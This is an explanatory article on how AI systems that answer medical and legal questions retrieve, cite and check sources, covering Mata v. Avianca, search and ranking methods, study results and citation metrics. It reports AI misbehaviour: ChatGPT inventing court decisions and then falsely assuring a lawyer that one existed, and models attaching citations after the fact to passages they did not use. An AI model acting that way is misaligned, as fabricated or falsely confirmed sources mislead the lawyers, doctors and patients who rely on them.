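# How AI systems check medical and legal answers against sources, and where the checks fail

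## What it takes to verify an AI answer

Many AI systems that answer medical and legal questions first search a document collection or the web. They write an answer from what they find and cite their sources so that a doctor, lawyer or patient can check it. Some also check the draft against those sources before showing it to anyone. Without these steps, a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) can present false statements in the same confident prose as true ones.

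The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the federal court in New York that ended in sanctions in 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year deadline set by a treaty, the Montreal Convention. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT for case law and specific holdings. He had never used it before and thought it was a kind of search engine. According to the judge's ruling, Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), ChatGPT made up six decisions. Schwartz, the colleague who signed the filing and their firm had to pay a $5,000 penalty, largely because the two lawyers stood by the cases after Avianca's side reported that it could not find them.

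The six invented cases looked real. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, for example, came with a court, the names of three real judges, a docket number, and a volume and page in the official reports. The docket number and page belonged to other cases. Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and found nothing, but he thought it might be unpublished. He later asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the two big legal databases.

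That reply was worthless as evidence because, like the invention, it came from model memory, which is what a model can state from its training without looking anything up. Early versions of ChatGPT had no search component, and *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that such models commonly invent titles and authors. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) points out that a conversational answer does not show which of its statements come from a document and which the model generated. A reader can only judge how such an answer sounds or redo the research from the beginning, as Avianca's lawyers and the court had to.

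### From question to checked answer

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives the reader something to open. A model receives text from real documents and writes its answer from that text. In a system with every safeguard in place, the work runs like this:

1. The system searches for passages that bear on the question. A passage is a piece of a document, usually a few paragraphs long, and the search is called retrieval.
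2. A model writes an answer from the passages and cites them for its claims. A claim is one factual statement that somebody could check by itself.
3. If no passage fits, the system declines to answer or tells the user that it found no support. This is abstention.
4. The system compares the draft with the passages, usually by an entailment check: a model judges whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
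5. If several sources bear on the question, the system weighs them against one another.
6. The reader receives the answer with its citations and decides what to open.

A mistake in one step on this list carries into the later ones. If the search misses the right guideline, the model writes its draft from the wrong one, and the entailment check then compares the draft with that same wrong guideline. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a test of an AI agent on the files of patients with a blood cancer, shows how reviewers can trace a poorly supported answer to its cause. Sometimes the search had not returned the relevant document, and sometimes the agent had the document but ignored or misread it. In other cases the patient's file did not contain the answer, and the agent should have abstained.

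### Four questions about a citation

A citation can fail in four different ways. Each row below is a separate case based on one of two invented claims, one about a fictional drug called tarvolin and one about a fictional state called Westmark.

| Question | "The starting dose of tarvolin for adults over 75 is 5 mg a day." | "A tenant in Westmark has 14 days to appeal an eviction order." |
|---|---|---|
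| Does the source exist? | The answer cites a 2021 trial that nobody ran. | The answer cites a decision by volume and page, but a different decision starts on that page. |
| Does it support the claim? | The trial is real, but it enrolled nobody over 65. | The decision is real and concerns an eviction appeal, but the only issue in it was the filing fee. |
| Is it the right and current source? | A guideline does give 5 mg, but a newer edition has cut the dose to 2.5 mg. | A statute does give 14 days, but only for shops and offices. Home tenants have 7. |
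| Did the model use it? | The current guideline gives 5 mg, but the model wrote the figure from memory and added the guideline afterwards. | The right statute gives 14 days, but the model wrote the deadline from memory and added the statute because the wording matched. |

Existence is the easiest of the four to test, since a program can look the source up. A citation to a case, paper or web page that does not exist is a fabricated reference. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a study of AI-written Chinese legal reports, gives the example of a "Public Data Management Regulation", which has the title of a formal regulation but matches nothing in the legal sources. A dead link is harder to judge because it may once have worked. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each dead link in the Wayback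 Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as fabricated if the archive had no copy. By that test, 3% to 13% of the addresses were fabricated, depending on which of ten systems produced them. The systems, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent, are all older than today's models. The test can wrongly count a real page as fabricated if the archive never saved it.

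Checking whether a source supports an answer is harder, because a person or a program has to read the source. The Mata filing also failed this check. It cited some real decisions alongside the fake ones, but Castel found that only one of the real decisions fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other partly did. In medicine, Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an answer from GPT-4 with web search that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way through the patient. The page it cited dealt only with biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy.

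Near misses of this kind are the typical problem in law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) notes that a decision can share its doctrine, vocabulary and facts with a legal statement and still not support it. Some of the paper's test items therefore replace a citation with another case from the same document, and the hardest change only the page number. A source can also support the core of a claim but not the certainty with which it is stated. *SemanticCite* (2025) gives the example of a writer who claims that exercise "guarantees" a 50% cut in the risk of heart disease, and cites a source that reports a reduction of up to 50% in some studies.

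A system can cite real papers that do not support its claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on open biomedical questions, had two AI judges check 3,342 real citations from the model DeepSeek-V4 against the titles and abstracts of the cited papers. One judge found that 13.1% of the citations did not support the claim, and the other found 7.6%. Because the judges did not read the full papers, they may have missed support elsewhere in the text. Their disagreement also suggests that deciding whether a source supports a claim is partly a matter of judgment.

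Whether a source is the right and current one depends on who is asking. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system could answer yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does give 30 days to appeal. But the next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who asked on day 40 and trusted the answer might give up an appeal that was still open. For legal claims, *Position* also calls for checking whether the source was in force on the date in question and whether it carries the authority the answer gives it, since a dissent or an agency's help page does not bind a court.

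In health, the equivalent concerns are a study's design, its age, its patients and the standing of its publisher. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scores an answer's fidelity to its source separately from the source's suitability, and its examples show that an answer can do well on one and badly on the other. One answer attributed a fabricated claim to an authoritative source, while another accurately reported a source that nobody should have used.

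The last question is whether the model used the source, which researchers call citation faithfulness. A reader who opens the citation may find nothing wrong even if the model didn't use it. Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions: the document was among those the system retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model may have taken this from a retrieved document, or it may have written it from memory and then looked for a document that supported it, and the printed answer would be the same in both cases.

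Reading a cited page cannot show whether the model used it to produce the answer, so researchers change the documents and see whether the citation changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to the end of another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. Citations moved in the same way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set from the wider web. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small one from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the large models of late 2026. The experiment shows that a citation can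 follow matching words instead of meaning, but it does not show where the model got the answer.

Even when a source supports a claim, it matters whether the system wrote the claim from the source or from memory, because the source may change. If the publisher of the tarvolin guideline lowers the dose, a system that writes from the guideline will give the new dose. A system that writes from memory may go on giving the old dose while citing the new guideline for it.

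### Truth and support are different things

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true, and a claim can be either one without the other. For example, Heath Ledger did play the Joker, so the answer with the cartoon citation is true even though the citation doesn't support it.

An answer can also match its source and still be false. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that in 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes. The team posted two fake studies of it on a preprint server, a site for papers that no journal has reviewed. Popular chatbots were soon offering it as an explanation for sore, itchy eyes, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test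 AI. It failed miserably*. An answer that accurately summarised and cited one of those studies would pass an entailment check, because the study supports the claim even though the disease does not exist. Comparing a draft with its sources can only establish that they support it, not that they are right, so the choice of source needs its own check.

Careful studies therefore grade whether an answer is correct separately from whether its sources support it. In the myeloma test, reviewers scored whether the cited records supported an answer, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Other studies use the word "hallucination" for either problem, and they do not always define it the same way. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reserves it for statements that are factually wrong and contradict established knowledge. Das, Abualhaija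 and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, count every claim that the evidence contradicts or does not address. A true but unsupported statement is a hallucination only under the second definition, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

### One failure in a long answer

The claim-level failure rate is the share of claims that fail, while the answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one failing claim. A lawyer who signs a whole brief should care about the answer-level rate, because a single invented case can be enough for a sanction.

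If each claim fails with probability *p*, and claims fail independently of one another, then a claim passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* claims in an answer pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an AI system gets 2% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with 15 claims has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.98^15) of containing at least one error. To lower that chance to 5%, the system would have to get no more than about one claim in 290 wrong.

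A model whose claims fail less often can still produce as many answers containing a failure if it makes more claims per answer. Das and colleagues tested several models on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, using the same keyword search to supply the passages. GPT-5 failed on 1.5% of its claims and the older Mixtral-8x7B on 3.4%. Yet 20.1% of answers contained a failure for both models, because GPT-5 averaged 17.9 claims per answer and Mixtral averaged 10.1.

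The formula assumes that claims fail independently, but real failures tend to cluster. For GPT-5, it predicts that about 24% of answers contain a failure, not far above the 20.1% that the study found. For the small model Llama3-8B on questions about a French-language civil code, with 17.9% of claims failing and 6.1 claims per answer, it predicts about 70%, but the real figure was 45.8%. Part of the gap arises because the formula uses averages, while answers vary in length. But 44 of the 77 answers that failed contained two or more bad claims, which is consistent with clustering.

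One reason may be that one error makes another more likely. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that Qwen3 models were more likely to produce an unsupported claim right after another unsupported claim, by a factor that rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got bigger. Some of this effect comes from hard topics, on which every claim is less reliable. When the analysis included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the factor fell to between 1.08 and 1.71.

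*AgenticFinBench* (2026) sorted answers to financial questions from Kimi K3, a current model, into four groups by number of claims. The share of claims that the graders could not confirm stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%, but the share of answers with at least one such claim rose from 43% in the shortest group to 81% in the longest. Across all 18 set-ups in the test, the worst tenth of the questions held between 38% and 93% of the unconfirmed claims, so a reviewer who can find those questions can catch a large part of these claims without reading every answer.

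## Finding the passages

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave RAG its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, each with one question written by the RAG system and one by a similar model without retrieval. They found the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and less factual in 7.1%. The system still relied partly on the model's memory. On one set of questions, it answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

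That system searched once per question, a design that *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes as still common in medicine. Many current AI assistants instead search the web repeatedly. The model reads the first results, writes a new query for whatever is missing and searches again, so it may recover from a bad first search. But each search still has to pick a few passages from a huge collection, and the basic methods for doing that have changed less.

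### Splitting and indexing

The system first splits every document into passages, because a question about one dose can be answered without a whole textbook. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of words, even in the middle of a sentence. Neighbouring passages usually overlap a little, so a sentence cut off at the end of one may appear whole in the next. Other methods cut at paragraphs, headings or section numbers, or have a language model choose the boundaries.

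A long passage may cover several topics and not closely match a question about any one of them. A short one can leave out words needed to understand it. For example, "Halve the dose in kidney disease" is no help if the drug's name is in the previous passage. One remedy is to have a language model add a sentence or two of context to the top of each passage, such as the name of the drug and the guideline.

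The system then builds an index so that it does not have to reread every passage for each question. An index for word search lists the passages in which each word occurs. An index for embedding search, which compares meanings, stores a list of numbers for each passage. In *Chunking German Legal Code*, Prior, Milanova and Schultz (2026) built embedding indexes of the German Civil Code. This took 51 seconds when each section was one passage, and between 9 and 12 hours when a language model chose the passage boundaries. When a document such as a guideline changes, the system has to index it again. Until then, searches will keep finding the old edition.

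### Ranking by words

The standard formula for word search is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. For a query *Q* and a passage *D*, it adds up a score for each query word *t* that occurs in the passage. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, write it in this form:

BM25(*Q*, *D*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ × *K*)

*K* = 1 − *b* + *b* × (length of *D* / average passage length)

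IDF(*t*) = ln[(*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)]

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the passage, *N* is the number of passages in the collection, and *n* is the number of passages that contain the word. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and *k*₁ controls how quickly this levels off. *K* lowers the score of long passages, which are more likely to contain a given word by chance, and *b* controls how strongly. Common settings are 1.2 to 2 for *k*₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for *b*.

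Suppose a doctor searches for "tarvolin dose elderly", using the fictional drug from the earlier examples. The collection has 10,000 passages with an average length of 12 words. "Tarvolin" occurs in 20 of them, which gives it an IDF of 6.19, and "dose" occurs in 1,500, which gives it 1.73. With *k*₁ = 1.5 and *b* = 0.75, two passages score as follows:

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Patients over 75 start tarvolin at 2.5 mg daily." | "The trial compared a morning dose of tarvolin with an evening dose in young adults." |
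| *K* | 0.25 + 0.75 × 9/12 = 0.81 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 15/12 = 1.19 |
| "tarvolin" | 6.19 × 2.5 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.81) = 7.0 | 6.19 × 2.5 / (1 + 1.5 × 1.19) = 5.6 |
| "dose" | 0 | 1.73 × 5 / (2 + 1.5 × 1.19) = 2.3 |
| "elderly" | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 7.0 | 7.9 |

Passage B ranks first, although only passage A answers the question. Passage A has "over 75" where the doctor typed "elderly", and it gives the dose without using the word "dose".

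### Ranking by meaning

Embedding search can find passage A despite the different wording. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a model computes from a text. The model has learned, usually from many pairs of questions and relevant passages, to give similar numbers to texts that belong together. The system computes an embedding for the query and compares it with the stored embedding of each passage, often by cosine similarity:

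cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that only their direction counts. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the doctor's query is (0.8, 0.6), passage A is (0.6, 0.8) and passage B is (1, 0). All three have length 1. The query's similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 with passage A and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 with passage B, so passage A now ranks first.

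This method uses one list of numbers to represent everything in a passage, so exact details can get lost. Clavié and colleagues cite LIMIT, a test built to expose this problem. It measured Recall@20, the share of the relevant documents that appear in the top 20 results. BM25 scored above 95%, while the best models with one embedding per document scored below 10%. Embeddings do much better on ordinary questions, but a lawyer searching for an exact phrase or a section number has good reason to want word search as well. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results.

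### Re-ranking, rewriting and filtering

Embedding search is fast because the system computes the passages' embeddings before anyone asks a question. A re-ranker is slower but compares each passage with the query more closely. It is usually a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query together with one passage and scores the pair. It could detect that passage B concerns young adults and the query does not. Because it must run once per passage, systems use it only on a shortlist. Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, used a small cross-encoder that scored 50 candidates in about 80 milliseconds, and they passed the best 10 to the language model.

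These methods work better together than alone. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested them on code, fiction and scientific papers, adding a note of context to the top of each passage. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) reports that the notes cut failures to retrieve the right material in the top 20 passages by 35% when the system used embeddings alone. Adding BM25 brought the reduction to 49%, and adding a re-ranker brought it to 67%.

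A system can also change the query, because patients often use different words from those in guidelines. Someone may ask about swollen ankles when the relevant passage uses the term "peripheral oedema". A language model can translate the question into technical terms or split it into several searches. It can also draft an answer from memory and search with the draft, because the draft may resemble the right passage more than the question does. But if the draft is wrong, the search may return passages that support the wrong answer.

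Filtering removes irrelevant passages. A program can drop everything from the wrong state or from before a certain date, and a model can judge whether each remaining passage helps answer the question. A filter can also remove the right passage. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used keyword filters to save computing time, but the filters sometimes removed valid provisions because a state had worded its law differently.

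### Measuring a search

Kim and colleagues judge a search by the facts that an adequate answer needs, which they call must-have statements. A passage is relevant if it supports at least one of them, fully or partly. Three rates then describe the top *k* passages:

- Precision@k is the share of those passages that are relevant.
- Miss@k is the share of questions for which none of them is relevant.
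- Coverage@k is the share of must-have statements that at least one of them supports.

This example scores the top four passages for each of two questions. The first question asks how to prescribe tarvolin to a patient over 75, and an adequate answer needs the starting dose, the maximum dose, a kidney test and a warning about blood thinners. Three of the four passages give only the starting dose and the fourth is irrelevant, so precision is 75% (3/4) and coverage is 25% (1/4). The second question asks how to appeal an eviction in the fictional state of Westmark, and all four passages are irrelevant, so precision and coverage are both 0%. Averaged over the two questions, Precision@4 is 37.5% and Coverage@4 is 12.5%. Miss@4 is 50% because the search found no relevant passages for one of the two questions.

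### When retrieval made medical answers worse

Kim and colleagues used these measures to follow the evidence from the search to the finished answer. Their paper first appeared in 2025, and the latest version, from 2026, includes newer models. They took 100 questions that patients asked on an online consultation platform and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, for 800 answers in total. Eighteen medical experts (nine medical students and nine residents or clinical fellows) made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers. The experts who graded the answers did not know which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

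The team surveyed 35 published studies of medical RAG to make their set-up typical. Their system used MedCPT, an embedding model trained on searches of the medical database PubMed, to search research articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. It gave the models the top 16 passages.

Only 21.8% of those passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. Coverage was 27.8% for the exam-style questions and 53.6% for the patients' questions. Retrieving more passages raised coverage slowly and brought in more irrelevant text.

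The models then chose poorly among the retrieved passages. Of those GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant, and it cited fewer than half of the relevant passages it received. Llama's figures were 43.0% and 27.4%. Among GPT-4o's references, 11.1% matched no retrieved passage, compared with 34.5% of Llama's. The team looked up a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's, so a system that retrieves real documents can still produce fabricated references.

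Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The experts counted a statement as factual if it agreed with the expert answer or established medical knowledge, and an answer as factual only if all its statements were. The share of factual answers fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it for GPT-4o, and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of answers that contained every must-have statement also fell, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama. GPT-4o's drop in factuality is 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were factual, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The result does rule out a large improvement from this kind of search on these questions.

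### Why it happened

Kim and colleagues trace the two kinds of error to different causes. False statements were more common when the models cited irrelevant passages. GPT-4o's statements were factual 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of that material in its answer.

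When the search failed to find a fact, the models were more likely to omit it than they were without retrieval. For these facts, Llama's completeness score fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it, and GPT-4o's from 58.1% to 56.4%. The models had apparently known some of these facts but left them out once they had passages to write from. This comparison is more convincing than the one about citations because it covers the same facts with and without retrieval. In the citation comparison, a hard question could produce both a bad citation and a false statement without one causing the other.

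The search itself failed partly because it looked for passages similar to the question. To tell two diseases apart, a doctor may need a passage about a finding that isn't in the question. An embedding model tends to return passages on the question's topic, which may not contain that finding.

### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both problems. To improve the search, they had each model answer the question without retrieval and used that answer, including its reasoning, as the new query. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments and had it filter the top 256 results. If the filter removed every passage, the model answered without any.

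They tested the repaired system on 2,374 new questions from five medical benchmarks. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RAG with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
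| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RAG lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models. All nine did better with the repairs than with ordinary RAG, but the two strongest, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, still did no better than without retrieval. On 1,278 case challenges from the JAMA medical journals, GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% without retrieval, 80.4% with ordinary RAG and 84.4% with the repairs. GPT-5.4's remaining one-point losses on the benchmarks are small enough to be chance, but its five-point loss from ordinary RAG on the JAMA cases is too large to be chance.

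The repaired search was still unreliable. The team checked it by hand on 27 of the JAMA cases with Llama-3.1-8B. With the repairs, 53.7% of the top eight passages were relevant, up from 41.7%, and they covered 41.1% of the must-have statements, up from 33.6%. But the search found nothing relevant in six cases, up from five. In a child's case, the model's first guess was parvovirus. The search then looked for evidence about it and missed the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis.

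The strongest models gained nothing, probably because their training had already covered most of what the collection contained. Benchmarks and published cases test established knowledge, so a relevant passage adds little, while an irrelevant one can still mislead. Strong models may still need retrieval for information that could not have been in their training data, such as a guideline that changed last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's file. The study also tested only systems that search once per question, and an agent that searches again after a poor result might do better. In addition, GPT-5.4 is older than the strongest models of late 2026. Developers of medical systems therefore have reason to test the same model with and without retrieval, and to repeat the test when the model or the collection changes.

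### Why legal text is hard to search

In law, the words that decide a question are often outside the provision that seems to answer it. Prior and colleagues give examples from the German Civil Code. The first subsection of section 122 requires a person who withdraws from a declaration by avoiding it to pay compensation, but the second removes that duty if the other side knew, or should have known, of the ground for avoiding it. Section 437 lists a buyer's remedies for defective goods mostly by pointing to other sections. Many provisions apply to a "consumer" without mentioning section 13, which defines the term. Single words also matter, since the code distinguishes acting "immediately" from acting "without undue delay".

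Splitting the text into passages can make this worse. When Prior and colleagues had a language model choose the boundaries, it separated a rule in section 112 from its exception. The rule lets a minor who runs a business with the family court's approval make the contracts the business needs. The exception, in the next sentence, covers contracts for which the minor's legal representative would need the court's approval. A system that retrieved only the passage containing the rule could confidently give a wrong answer with an accurate citation.

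To compare ways of splitting the code, the team searched all of it with 525 questions in everyday language and measured Recall@10, the share of the relevant sections that appeared in the top ten results. Splitting by subsection did best, at 0.47, followed by splitting by section, at 0.46. Passages of a fixed length were among the worst. The test may favour the code's own divisions, since its answer key lists whole sections. Even the best method missed more than half of the relevant sections on average. One question asked when a tenant could demand her deposit back after a change of landlord, but one of the two sections she needed is titled "Limitation of compensation claims and of the right of removal".

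Better splitting does not solve the problem of cross-references. Jalocha and Michelsen give the example of a question about who recovers their costs if a police officer fails to complete training through the officer's own fault. The passage with the answer says that the police recover their costs in the cases listed in paragraph 4(1). Only paragraph 4(1) mentions the officer's fault, so a search that looks at each passage separately is unlikely to connect the answer with the question. On sets of such questions from Danish and Polish law, the best systems reached a Recall@10 of 55% and 59%, even with notes of context on each passage. The researchers made these sets deliberately hard by keeping only questions on which a search without context had failed.

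Some systems follow the references in a law. *LabourCrew* (2026) describes a program for labour law that splits a statute only where the statute's numbering starts a new unit, and stores the links between rules, provisos and the sections they refer to. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system for the Japanese Civil Code that searches the retrieved articles for citations and adds the cited articles, so that 10 candidates typically become 11 to 17. This works when an article cites another by number, but not for a word like "consumer", for which the system also needs a record of which terms the law defines and where.

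### Re-ranking for better legal citations

Case law has a similar problem, because many judgments share a vocabulary but decide different things. Elganayni and Saleh studied this with 1,116 questions about the European Court of Human Rights, each with an answer that cites particular paragraphs of the court's judgments. An embedding search returned 50 candidates per question. It found the paragraphs that experts had cited but ranked them below passages that merely sounded like the question. The cited paragraphs had an average rank of 37.4, while a random order would have put them at about 25.5.

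The two researchers trained a re-ranker, a cross-encoder, to predict which passages would influence the answer. They removed passages from the model's input, a few at a time, and measured how much less likely the original answer became. Passages whose removal made a large difference got high scores. The re-ranker learned to predict these scores from the question and the passage alone, so the system did not have to repeat the removals for every new question. It raised the experts' paragraphs to an average rank of 11.1 for the language model Mistral-7B and 12.0 for Llama-3-8B.

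The citations also improved. In an automatic entailment check, the cited passages supported 79.8% of Mistral's cited sentences, up from 74.8%, and 75.5% of Llama's, up from 72.8%. Elganayni and Saleh call this measure citation faithfulness, but it doesn't test whether the model used the source. A re-ranker without the special training raised Mistral's score by only 1.7 points and Llama's by 1.5, so most of Mistral's improvement and nearly half of Llama's came from the training.

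One question asked how to decide which electronic data the prosecution must disclose to the defence. Eight of the first ten passages retrieved were about balancing press freedom against privacy, probably because they shared the words "criteria" and "disclosure" with the question. Mistral's answer presented the press criteria as rules for criminal trials. Re-ranking moved a judgment on the defence's role in disclosure from eighth place to first, and the answer then began with the right area of law. For a question about marriage rights, re-ranking moved the key paragraph from 46th place to third. A system that kept only the first ten results of the initial search would not have passed that paragraph to the model.

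These are small, older models, and no lawyer graded the answers. The re-ranker also learned which passages sway a model, and those are not necessarily good law. Exact agreement with the experts rose only slightly, from 8.9 to 9.4 out of 100 for Mistral and from 9.9 to 10.3 for Llama, on a score that combines the share of the model's citations that were on the experts' list with the share of the experts' citations that the model found.

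## Writing the answer and attaching citations

Once the search has chosen its passages, the system combines them with the user's question and some instructions into one text, called the prompt. The model writes its answer as a continuation of that text. For the fictional drug tarvolin, a prompt could have these parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer from the passages below. After every factual sentence, give the number of the passage that supports it. If the passages do not answer the question, say so. |
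| Passage 1 (current guideline) | Patients over 75 start tarvolin at 2.5 mg once a day. |
| Passage 2 (current guideline) | Test kidney function before the first dose of tarvolin. |
| Passage 3 (trial from 2021) | Tarvolin lowered blood pressure more than a placebo did in adults under 65. |
| Passage 4 (drug label) | The kidneys remove most tarvolin from the body. |
| Question | How should an 80-year-old start tarvolin? |

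Developers also have to decide whether the model may answer from memory. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) told a medical model to make no claims beyond the retrieved text and to state openly when the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) let its model answer from memory if the document was irrelevant, as long as it added no citation. The looser rule produces more answers, but readers have to notice which sentences lack a citation. Neither rule guarantees compliance, because instructions only make some outputs more likely. A model can still write a sentence from memory and put a passage number after it.

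### When memory and passages disagree

A model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Before each one, it computes the probability of every possible continuation, based on the prompt and its training. Suppose most of the training texts about tarvolin gave its old starting dose of 5 mg. After "start tarvolin at", the model's training makes "5 mg" more likely, and passage 1 makes "2.5 mg" more likely. The model may write 2.5 mg and cite passage 1, as the developer intended. But it may also write 5 mg and cite passage 1, or write 2.5 mg and add a blood test schedule from its training that was meant for the higher dose.

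Developers usually want a model to follow the retrieved passages over what it learned in training, because a guideline or statute may have changed since then. But a model that always follows its passages will answer wrongly when retrieval returns the wrong ones, as Llama did with the comic-book Poison Ivy.

On familiar topics, a model can often answer correctly from memory, which hides any failure to use the passages it was given. Chen and colleagues tested an early version of their model on 800 questions from medical benchmarks. It answered 69.6% correctly with its passages and 57.9% when they replaced every passage with a notice that the search had found nothing. Some of the correct answers without passages were lucky guesses, since most of the questions were multiple choice. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the passages in its prompt.

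### Three ways to cite

Van Dort and Heuss note that many leading systems have the model write its citations along with the answer. This takes only one pass, but the model predicts each passage number the same way it predicts the rest of the text. The number can be wrong or refer to no passage at all, as some of GPT-4o's references did in Kim and colleagues' study.

A system can instead finish the answer first and then search for the passage that best fits each sentence. It attaches the passage if an entailment check finds that it supports the sentence. This works with any model, and sentences without support can stay uncited. But the search may find support for a sentence that the model wrote from memory. If the model wrote an outdated dose of 5 mg, the search might find the old edition of the guideline, and the citation would make the dose look well sourced.

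Software can also attach exact quotations. The developer supplies the documents, and the software divides them into sentences. As the model writes, it indicates which sentences support each statement, and the software copies them from the document into the citation. Anthropic introduced such a feature, Citations, for its Claude models in January 2025. Because the software does the copying, the model cannot misquote the document or cite one that the developer did not supply. The reader can also check the wording without searching the whole source.

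The model still selects what to quote, so an accurate quotation can fail to support the statement. For example, a model could quote passage 1 for the claim that all adults start at 2.5 mg. A quotation can also leave out the most important sentence, such as the exception to a rule. Even an exact quotation does not prove that the model got its statement from the quoted passage.

### Citation recall and precision

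ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, scores citations with two rates. An entailment model makes the judgments.

- Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages, taken together, fully support them. A sentence without a citation counts as a failure.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to this support. A citation counts only if its sentence has full support. In addition, the passage must either support the sentence alone or be one that the other cited passages cannot do without.

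Here is a three-sentence answer to the question about tarvolin:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An 80-year-old should start at 2.5 mg once a day." | 1 and 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "Test kidney function first, since the kidneys remove most of the drug." | 2 and 4 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
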